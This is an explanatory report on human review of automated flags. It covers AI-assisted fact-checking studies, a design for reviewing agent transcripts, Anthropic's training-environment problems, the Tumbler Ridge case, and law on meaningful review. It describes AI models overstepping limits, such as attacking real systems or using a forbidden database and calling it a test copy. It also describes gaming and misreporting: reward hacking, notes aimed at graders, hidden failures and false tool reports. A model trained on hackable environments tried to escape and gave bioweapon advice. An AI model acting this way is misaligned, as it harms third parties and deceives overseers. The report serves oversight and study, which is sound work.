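The hard part of reviewing a 40-page transcript is often finding the relevant lines. AI can help with this, and the best experiment on how much of its output to show reviewers comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each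 sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

The AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual people judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of several people. Using people's votes for those 280 and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

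The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the difficult sentences, each with a separate group of about 70 people. Only one significantly improved accuracy over working unaided. It showed people the search results and the quotations the AI had selected, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%.

The results are clearer when divided by whether the AI's verdict was right. People who saw only the search results and quotations did better than unaided people when it was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts made little difference in either case.

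When people who were shown the quotations voted on the difficult sentences, the combined accuracy of people and AI rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may account for some of this, because the later round was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. In a round after that, people working alone had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. By then the quotations no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A developer who finds that some kind of help works for new reviewers should test it again once those reviewers have experience.

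Unlike fact-checkers, who look for sources outside the sentence, transcript reviewers look for a few important lines inside a long document. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistance on several kinds of material, including long passages and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. They had GPT-5-mini divide each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages, though the study included at most 30 of those questions. It did not change their accuracy in detecting deception.

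Xu and colleagues suggest that the model divided the deception cases by topic rather than by whether the AI was acting deceptively. A transcript assistant could do the same by producing questions about the billing program an agent was repairing, but none about why the agent logged in to another machine. The developer can reduce this risk by writing the main questions itself, such as "Which systems did the agent connect to?" and "Which of them was it allowed to use?"

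In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks that included unsafe plans by AI agents and deceptive behaviour. They tested two kinds of help. One showed people a model's three most likely answers, each with a short argument. The other divided the task into smaller questions, most of which the model had already answered. Groups of three, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time without help, 61.7% with the three answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

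Those averages hide a large loss. On questions that the model got wrong when it worked alone, the groups' accuracy fell from about 36% to between 20% and 22% with either kind of help. They recognised 90% of the unsafe agent plans unaided, but only 81% with the three answers and 85% with the smaller questions. They got better at recognising safe plans, so the help moved them towards calling plans safe, which is the wrong direction for people whose job is to catch unsafe ones. (Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop.)

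Showing people three of the model's answers did not fix this. On a set of cases about lying AI models, when the model's top answer was wrong but one of the other two was correct, people who chose one of the three picked the correct one only 11% of the time. This happened even though the answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence.

The same study gives a good reason to protect people's own judgment. On 12.7% of all questions, the unaided group was right and the model Sonnet was wrong. The mistakes of the two models tested, Sonnet and Gemini, also overlapped more with each other than with people's mistakes. If these models are typical, a developer that wants a second opinion on an AI's verdict would therefore get more from a person who hasn't seen the verdict than from another model.

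AI-written critiques also have mixed results. Jain and colleagues cite work in which CriticGPT, an AI critic, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. AI critics that report more real problems also tend to report more invented ones.

Summaries are probably the riskiest kind of help, because the reviewer can't see what a summary leaves out. In the radiology cases described earlier, models asked about one problem often failed to mention a more urgent one. An index of exact quotations with page numbers is safer. The software can confirm that each quotation appears in the transcript, and the reviewer can read the surrounding lines. An index can also omit things, but reviewers are less likely to mistake it for a complete account.

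### The subject's own explanation

Some of the most persuasive material in a case comes from the person or model under review. A fraud suspect explains where the money came from, and an AI agent writes down its reasoning as it works. In the case described earlier, a model's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

Anthropic made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it reported that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written about its own beliefs. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Claude Mythos 5 continued to attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

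Another Anthropic test resembles an experiment on reading order. Researchers gave separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual commands from the incident, without the reasoning that preceded them. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. The test used models rather than people, but a human reviewer who has just read 39 pages about a simulation would probably also find page 40 less alarming than if they had read it alone.

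Misleading accounts are a common problem with agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misreported what their tools had returned or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also cite a study of experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

Reviewers should look at the subject's actions and the outside records before reading the subject's explanation. Outside records are those the subject can't write or edit, such as a network log kept by another machine, a bank statement or a hospital's admission record. The commands in an agent's transcript show what it tried to do, and outside records show what happened as a result.

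The explanation still belongs in the review. Mythos 5's reasoning contained some of the strongest evidence against it, because it repeatedly noted that its next step would work whether its surroundings were real or simulated. An explanation can also clear someone. If a benefit claimant says that a large deposit was a loan from her sister, the reviewer can look for a loan agreement, which they would not have known to do from a score or bank statement. The reviewer can treat the explanation as a claim to check, and will check it better after seeing the evidence it has to explain.

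### A review screen for one transcript

An earlier section described a hypothetical transcript in which the screen highlights a harmless command on page 3, but the break-in is on page 40. Suppose the agent's task was to repair a billing program. On page 3, it opened a settings file containing a password it needed for the job. On page 40, it used a different password to enter the company's live customer database, which it had no permission to use. In its notes, the agent described that database as a copy made for testing.

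The review software could present the case in this order:

| Field | What the reviewer sees or enters |
|---|---|
| Task and permissions | The developer's original instructions: repair the billing program, change files in one folder, use only the test database |
| Actions | Every command and its result, in order, with the agent's comments and reasoning hidden |
| Outside records | Files changed: all in the permitted folder. Network log: complete, with one connection to the live customer database |
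| First judgment | The reviewer enters "exceeded its permissions", "fairly confident" and "page 40", and can't edit this later |
| Screen's flag | "Possible password theft, page 3. About 1 in 10 flags with scores like this were bad" |
| AI index | Exact quotations from pages 3, 17 and 40, with links and no verdict |
| Agent's explanation | Its reasoning and final report, next to the actions they describe |
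| Final judgment | The reviewer enters "unchanged" and "the network log shows that this was the live database" |

The reviewer sees the agent's permissions first, because recognising a forbidden action requires knowing what was allowed. The permissions should come from the developer's settings, since an agent restating its task may overstate what it was allowed to do.

Hiding the agent's comments makes the list of actions shorter and less persuasive. It also makes some actions harder to understand, and an unexplained command can look sinister. The reviewer should therefore be able to give "can't tell yet" as a first judgment and continue.

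The software should show whether the outside records are complete. If the network log is missing, it should display "no log available", because a reviewer could take an empty field to mean that the agent had connected to nothing. A reviewer who sees that message knows that the agent's own account is the only evidence about its connections.

If the flag came first, the reviewer would probably turn to page 3, find that the agent was allowed to open the settings file, and dismiss the case. If the agent's explanation came first, the reviewer might reach page 40 already believing that the database was a test copy. In the order above, the reviewer connects the login on page 40 with the network log before seeing either the flag or the explanation.

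The reviewer sees the index after making a first judgment because the index could also point to the wrong place. But the radiologists at Mars show that people tend to ignore help once they have made up their minds. The software can counter this by prompting the reviewer to open each quotation and note whether the agent's permissions covered it. A reviewer who had missed page 40 would then have to look at the login and find a permission that allowed it.

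The developer should time this procedure before adopting it. If it takes 12 minutes per transcript instead of 10, reviewing the 774 highest-scoring flags will take 155 hours, but the team has only 150. In that case, the developer could keep the full sequence for flags about possible break-ins and leave out the index for flags about edits to the wrong file.

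## Upholding, dismissing and escalating a flag

The reviewer of the billing transcript concluded that the agent had exceeded its permissions. That conclusion changes nothing until the reviewer turns it into a disposition, by upholding the flag, dismissing it or escalating it. A reviewer can get from a flag to a disposition in six steps, shown here for the same transcript:

1. Restate the suspected problem as a question. The flag was "Possible password theft, page 3", so the question is whether the agent used any password without permission, on any page.
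2. Check the original evidence. Here that means the agent's commands and the network log, not a summary of them.
3. Look for an innocent explanation and test it. The agent may have opened the settings file because the job required it, and the developer's settings confirm this. The database on page 40 may have been a test copy, but the network log rules that out.
4. Choose a disposition. The reviewer upholds the flag.
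5. Record the reason, with the page number and the evidence that settled the question.
6. Send the result to the people who maintain the screen.

If the question in step 1 covers only page 3, the reviewer can answer it correctly and still get the case wrong.

The agent may have mistaken the live database for a copy. That matters for what the developer does next, but the flag is still correct because the agent accessed the live database without permission.

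In step 6, reviewers can easily tell the maintainers too little. If the maintainers hear only that the reviewer upheld the flag, they will count it as a success for a rule that reacts to settings files, even though the rule pointed to a harmless command and the screen missed the break-in 37 pages later. They need to know that the transcript was bad but the highlighted passage was fine. Dismissals need the same detail. If the reviewer writes only "false positive", the maintainers won't know what to fix. A reason such as "the developer's settings allowed the agent to open this file" suggests giving the screen access to those settings.

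### What a dismissal has to show

A reviewer needs to meet a higher standard when dismissing a flag than when upholding one. The owner of a flagged item will object if a reviewer wrongly upholds the flag, but a wrong dismissal may never be discovered.

In the invented example, the team reads the 774 highest-scoring flagged transcripts, of which 75 are bad, so the odds that any one of them is harmless are about 9 to 1. If the developer considers a miss as bad as 100 false alarms, a reviewer should dismiss a flag only when the odds that the transcript is harmless are more than 100 to 1.

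Reading the transcript and finding nothing wrong doesn't meet that standard. As before, we assume that reviewers recognise 80% of bad transcripts. We also assume that they wrongly uphold 5% of harmless ones. They therefore find nothing wrong in 95% of harmless transcripts and 20% of bad ones, so finding nothing wrong raises the odds that a transcript is harmless to only about 44 to 1.

Testing an innocent explanation can provide the remaining evidence. Suppose nearly every harmless transcript comes with a complete network log showing no forbidden connection, but only one in five of the bad transcripts that reviewers miss does. Finding a clean log then raises the odds that the transcript is harmless to about 220 to 1, and the reviewer can dismiss the flag. A note from the agent claiming it had permission adds almost no evidence, because an agent that broke the rules could have written the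 same note.

A reasonable standard for dismissing a flag is that the reviewer names an innocent explanation that covers everything suspicious in the case, and cites evidence that would probably look different if the explanation were false. For a developer that screens for trivial mistakes, "I read it and found nothing" may be enough, because a miss does little harm.

### When the reviewer cannot tell

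Some flags will meet neither the standard for upholding nor the standard for dismissal. If the software offers only those two buttons, many unsure reviewers will probably click "dismiss" because it creates the least work for them.

The reviewer should escalate the case if somebody else could settle it. That person might have access to a log the reviewer can't open, know more about the software involved, or have the authority to question the people who ran the test. An escalation works better with a named recipient, a deadline and a specific question. "Was this database live on the day of the test?" will get an answer sooner than "Please take a look".

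Sometimes nobody can settle the case, for example because no log exists. Escalating it doesn't help, because a more senior reviewer would lack the same evidence. The developer should record the case as unresolved, start keeping the missing log, and act to avoid the more harmful mistake. For a possible break-in, that may mean treating the agent as unsafe until further tests are done. For a benefit claim, it usually means continuing to pay, since a family may depend on the money and the office can reopen the claim if new evidence appears.

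Escalation also takes time. If the reviewers in the example escalated a tenth of the 774 flags and a specialist spent half an hour on each, that would add about 39 hours of work a week. Reviewers who escalate almost everything probably lack evidence or training, and the developer should find out which.

### Anthropic's training environments

Anthropic discovered that its reviewers had been dismissing correct flags on the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use and a scoring rule. *Reward hacking* means getting the score without doing the task, for example by deleting the tests that a program was supposed to pass.

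In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also exploiting a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed the behaviour only late in training. By spring 2026, an automated review covered every environment before and during training. But a person had to decide on each flagged environment, and Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Flaws began to appear faster than the company could filter or fix them.

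Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in a fraction of runs. It tries hard to avoid this, because doing so could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. It traced the error to several faulty settings and concluded that years of messy code were causing other problems too.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. Its quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, while the owners of the environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic also introduced a specification that all environments and rewards must meet, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before another training run.

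During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings. It reinstated them only once they were fixed, which put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to use a flagged environment. If a reviewer can instead dismiss a flag with little evidence, the burden falls on whoever suspects a flaw.

Even so, reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, and the monitors missed other flawed environments. After the break-ins became known in July, Anthropic separately paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks. Some were still off at the end of August, awaiting human review.

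### What the wrong dismissals cost

To test how flawed environments affect a model, Anthropic also trained one on 80 real environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

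The experiment shows that flawed environments can be dangerous, but not how much harm the wrong dismissals did, because all 80 of its environments were flawed. In ordinary training, flawed environments are mixed with many sound ones. Anthropic suspects that its imperfect quality control contributed to the break-ins. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has also partly attributed its models' attack on Hugging Face to its training environments.

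A later assessment by Anthropic makes the connection less clear. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning that Claude Mythos 5 had shown in its break-in and found no single root cause. Such reasoning appeared in training transcripts but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. It has not published the new criteria, the number of correct flags its reviewers dismissed, how long the flawed environments stayed in use, or any test of whether the reviewers have improved. METR has agreed to investigate the break-ins, which is separate from checking the environment reviews.

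Anthropic also hasn't explained why its reviewers got these flags wrong, and the remedy depends on the reason. If they were rushed, stricter criteria will slow them down and lengthen the backlog unless they also get more time. If they couldn't recognise the flaws, they need training or a second reader. If the owners talked them out of correct flags, working more closely with owners could lead to more of these mistakes.

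### Consulting the owner

The owner of a flagged item is the person or team that built it or is responsible for it. For a training environment, this is usually the engineer who wrote the task. Owners often know things that nobody else could work out. For example, an environment that gives full marks for an empty file seems to reward cheating, but the owner may know that the task was to empty the file.

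Owners also want their work back in use. They may have a deadline, and may believe their environment is fine because they have never seen it fail. So the owner should supply evidence, and someone else should decide whether to uphold, dismiss or escalate the flag.

The reviewer should make a first judgment before talking to the environment's owner, and then test the owner's answer like any other innocent explanation. An owner might say "It's supposed to do that" about a flawed environment too. A task description that the owner wrote before the flag is better evidence. The reviewer can also run the environment with a deliberately lazy answer and see whether it still earns the reward.

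A reviewer can't easily overrule an owner who is also their manager, or whose project determines their bonus. The maintainers of the screen shouldn't decide either, because they look better when reviewers uphold its flags. A small company may have nobody without either conflict of interest. It can at least prevent owners from closing flags on their own work, let an owner who disagrees appeal to a named person, and keep the argument on file.

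Sometimes the reviewer shouldn't consult the owner at all. An investigator who asks a bank customer about a suspicious transfer may be warning a money launderer. A welfare office, by contrast, should hear from a claimant before it upholds a flag that would stop her payments, since she may be the only person who can explain a strange deposit.

### What a second reader adds

If two people each recognise 80% of bad cases and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the cases. At least one person will recognise the other 96%.

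How much of this gain the developer gets depends on what it does when the readers disagree. For the 774 flags in the example, with the error rates assumed above and independent mistakes, the results would be:

| Rule (assumed numbers) | Bad transcripts upheld, of 75 | Harmless transcripts upheld, of 699 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader decides | 60 | 35 |
| Uphold if either of two readers would | 72 | 68 |
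| Uphold only if both would | 48 | 2 |

The second rule suits a search for rare and serious harm. The third suits decisions that would hurt an innocent person, such as accusing a claimant of fraud, but it lets through more than a third of the bad cases. Review by the same two readers can be stricter or more lenient depending on the rule, so a company that advertises "two-person review" should explain which one it uses.

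Two people's mistakes are rarely independent. They may have had the same training, use the same AI index and be equally unfamiliar with some new kind of attack. What matters is the share $r$ of the first reader's misses that the second reader would recognise. Together they recognise

$$0.8 + 0.2\,r$$

of the bad cases. If $r$ is 80%, this gives 96%. If the second reader recognises only 40% of what the first one missed, the pair reaches 88%, or 66 of the 75 bad transcripts. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second reader adds nothing.

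A second reader also can't find what the evidence doesn't contain. Some of the cancers that both radiologists missed in the MASAI trial may have been invisible on the images or grown afterwards.

Seeing the first verdict also makes the second reader less independent, for the same reason that seeing an AI's answer does. The software should hide the first verdict until the second reader has entered a judgment. The developer can also choose readers with different backgrounds, such as a security engineer and somebody who knows the tests, or have one start from the network log and the other from the commands.

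### Re-reading dismissals

The developer can get the same result as the table's second rule without having two people read every case. If the first reader upholds a flag, a second reader can't change the outcome, so only the cases the first reader dismisses need another reading.

The first reader dismisses 679 of the 774 flags, including 15 bad cases, and upholds the other 95, of which 60 are bad and 35 are harmless. A second reading of all 679 dismissals would recover 12 of the 15 bad cases if the two readers' errors were independent. It would take 113 hours, but the first reading has already used 129 of the team's 150.

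In the remaining 21 hours, the team could re-read 126 dismissed transcripts or read the next 126 unread flags. About one in 45 dismissed transcripts is bad, compared with one in 88 unread flags. A random 126 dismissed transcripts would contain about 2.8 bad ones, of which an independent second reader would recognise about 2.2. Reading the unread flags would catch about one. Re-reading is the better use of the time as long as the second reader recognises more than about 40% of the bad transcripts that the first one missed.

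Re-reading a random sample of dismissed flags shows how often reviewers dismiss bad cases, but the team should use severity to decide which dismissals must get a second reading. For example, it could re-read every dismissed flag about a possible break-in, but only a sample of those about edits to the wrong file.

A second reader who receives only dismissals knows the first verdict on all of them, so the developer should mix in some flags that the first reader upheld. A third person should look at the cases where the two readers disagree, because the second reader's reversals can also be wrong. If the second reader went through all 679 dismissals, they would want to uphold 45 of the flags, and only 12 of those would be bad cases.

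### Tumbler Ridge

Even when reviewers uphold a correct flag, the response may be too weak, because each possible response has its own threshold. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on anonymous sources, that in June 2025 an automated system flagged conversations in which the user described gun violence. According to the report, the conversations alarmed OpenAI staff, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police.

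In a statement reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), OpenAI said it had banned the account for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" and had considered a referral. It decided against one because its rules required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it judged that the conversations didn't show such a risk.

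The screen flagged the account, and human reviewers upheld the flag. OpenAI told nobody outside the company because it judged that the case didn't meet its threshold for contacting the police.

OpenAI justified its high threshold by saying that an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown warns that stricter reporting will catch more innocent users. He cites automatic reports of child abuse images that implicated parents who had photographed their own child in the bath.

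A chat log may not reveal whether a threat is imminent. Castanet reported that police had visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. Neither OpenAI, which had the conversations, nor the police, who knew about the visits, could combine the two pieces of information. A reviewer who has only the conversations often can't tell how dangerous someone is, and the police are among the few who could find out more. Escalating to them is much easier to justify if an officer can check existing records before anyone visits the person's home.

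OpenAI has since changed its criteria. According to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*, the company wrote to Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that it would refer the same account to the police today. Mental health and behavioural professionals now help with difficult cases, and the criteria are more flexible when users don't mention a target, a method or a date. Solomon replied that he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying out the company's promises.

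OpenAI made that statement knowing what the shooter had done. It doesn't show how many harmless people would also meet the new criteria, or whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shootings.

The ban also failed. Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* reports that OpenAI found the second account only after police had named the shooter. After a reviewer upholds a flag, someone should therefore check later that the response worked.

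The government also asked OpenAI to review previously flagged cases and make sure it had reported them properly. Any organisation that changes a threshold should do the same, which is possible only if its reviewers recorded their reasons at the time.

British Columbia is suing OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general has asked for changes to Canada's Criminal Code to make AI accountable, iNFOnews.ca reports in *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). In November, Joveski's *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (2026) described a media report alleging that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories and engaged in graphic violent fantasies. If that is true,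 reviewers needed to judge the model's replies as well as the user's messages.

### Losing the skill to judge alone

Reviewers who always work with a screening tool may get worse at judging cases without one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the monitor during a colonoscopy. It was active only on some days.

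The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

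On days when the software was on, the rate was 25.3%. Both this rate and the rate on days when it was off were below the doctors' earlier 28.4%, although the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. Anyone who compared only the days with and without the software would conclude that it helped. A developer that wants to know whether a screen helps its reviewers should therefore measure their performance before introducing it.

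The study can't prove that the software caused the drop, because nobody randomly assigned doctors to use it. Poland also suspended its colorectal screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors might find less, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest at the start, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

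*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in this study. A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), offers evidence against skill loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used similar software. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they used the software and in 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but that gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy.

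The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. The Polish doctors might have become less attentive without losing any skill. But the Norwegian trial used a different measure, and some of its less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, so it could have missed a modest loss.

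Transcript reviewers will normally keep their automated screen, so their situation is closer to the Polish one. Reading some transcripts without flags or an AI index would give them practice, but a random selection of unflagged transcripts would be poor training, because at 86 a week the team in the example would come across a bad one only about once every two years. The practice set should therefore include bad transcripts from past reviews, with the flags removed and the correct answers available afterwards.

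## What the law counts as meaningful review

An AI developer can mostly decide how to review its agents' transcripts. A bank or a welfare office has less freedom, because people can lose a loan or an income as a result of its flags. In such cases, the law may require a human review that is more than a formality. Much of this law protects personal data. It would apply to the invented transcript screen only if the flags had serious consequences for people, for example if the developer used them to ban customers.

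### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a benefit or refusing a loan has such an effect. An organisation may still automate the decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, which normally include the right to have a person step in, to give one's side and to contest the result.

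Under joint guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid the rules on automated decisions by having someone routinely confirm the software's results without influencing them.

Green (2021) notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that regulators in the EU and the UK also warn that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the software too often. A high agreement rate is a good reason to look closer, but it proves little. If a bank's screen were right about 97% of the applications it flags, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 97% of the time. An audit of Viogén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed the software's recommendations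 in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about how independently the officers judged. To answer them, an auditor would need to know what the officers did when the software was wrong.

### Scores that someone else relies on

Sometimes one organisation calculates a score and another makes the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. It also pointed out that lenders, not SCHUFA, decide who gets a loan.

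The court held that calculating the score can be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation because it hadn't made a decision, and the bank couldn't give a proper one because it didn't know how the score worked.

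The CJEU did not say what counts as "strongly", and it did not examine what bank employees did with the applications. A welfare office therefore can't assume that having an official review flagged cases takes its screening tool outside Article 22. If almost everyone the tool flags loses their benefit, a court may conclude that the flag was the decision. The EDPS, in a paper that offers practical advice rather than legal interpretation, recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were deciding alone when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

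### Uber's human reviewers

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Some of the drivers had lost their accounts after Uber's software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that people had reviewed the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

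The law firm BDK Advokati reports that Uber had told the drivers the deactivations were final. The court treated one of the four drivers differently because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account. An interview gives the reviewer information the software didn't have, as phone calls did for the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, but it doesn't guarantee a fair decision.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time") (Metikoš, 2023) describes how the court also granted most of the drivers' requests for information about the companies' algorithms. The court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information drivers needed to understand the decisions. Uber later incurred a €584,000 penalty for failing to comply, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

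These rulings depended on evidence about particular reviews, so a company with better reviews, and records to prove it, might win a similar case. In a newer collective claim, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (2026), a foundation alleges that Uber's software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without any human involvement, and that no exception to Article 22 applies. Nobody could check the price of every ride by hand, so if the foundation is right, Uber would probably have to change how it makes these decisions rather than add reviewers.

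### Newer laws

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which means using personal data to predict or evaluate things about someone. Under the regulator's AI guidance, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh up a recommendation, consider other factors and be able to go against it.

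The Act also permits most solely automated decisions, whereas the EU prohibits them in principle. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention. In Britain, a decision that receives only symbolic review may therefore be lawful, but only if the organisation admits that the decision is automated and provides these safeguards.

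Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively and prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and benefit decisions, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

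For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this disproportionate. A second confirmation adds little if it relies on the same image, as it did before Robert Williams's arrest.

Some US states now require individual review of insurance denials. Under Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, an insurer's medical director must individually review a claim before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must use independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. This restriction applies to recommendations from a simple rule or a junior colleague as well as from AI. However, the law sets no minimum review time, so a director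 could still sign a denial after a glance. California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to make such denials.

An auditor can turn these tests into questions that records or a demonstration can answer:

| Legal test | Question for an auditor | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and its guidance | Could this reviewer change the outcome, and did they have all the relevant data? | The reviewer's software permissions, and past cases they overturned |
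| CJEU on scores | How often does someone with a bad score get a good outcome, and why? | Outcomes by score, with the reasons for each exception |
| Amsterdam Court of Appeal | What did the reviewer learn that the software didn't know? | Notes of interviews and further checks |
| UK Act of 2025 | Without the profile, would the file contain enough to decide the case? | A sample of files with the score removed |
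| AI Act, Article 14 | Can the reviewer disregard the output and stop the system? | A demonstration by an ordinary reviewer, not the vendor |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Did the medical director examine this claim individually? | The log of which records they opened |

### The four conditions in practice

A reviewer could have all the powers the law requires and still be too tired to use them. The four conditions in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* are useful because they also cover the reviewer's state of mind. The EDPS builds on these conditions and recommends measures for organisations.

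| Condition | An example of failure | Measures the EDPS recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power: the reviewer can change the outcome | A stop button that doesn't work | A working override, and no punishment for using it |
| Epistemic access: the reviewer knows enough about the case and the tool | A reviewer who doesn't know what risk to look for | Enough time, explanations, and training that includes the tool's past failures |
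| Self-control: the reviewer can pay attention and act on their own decision | A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders | Stable contracts, healthy hours, and short tasks that test attention |
| Fitting intentions: the reviewer wants to reduce the risk | A hiring manager who also has to check the hiring software for unfairness | A clear role, ethical training, and a workplace that puts people's rights before profit |

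The EDPS restates the third condition as the operator's ability to override the system, which is closer to the first condition. An auditor who followed that wording might check the override button for both conditions and never check how many hours the reviewers had worked.

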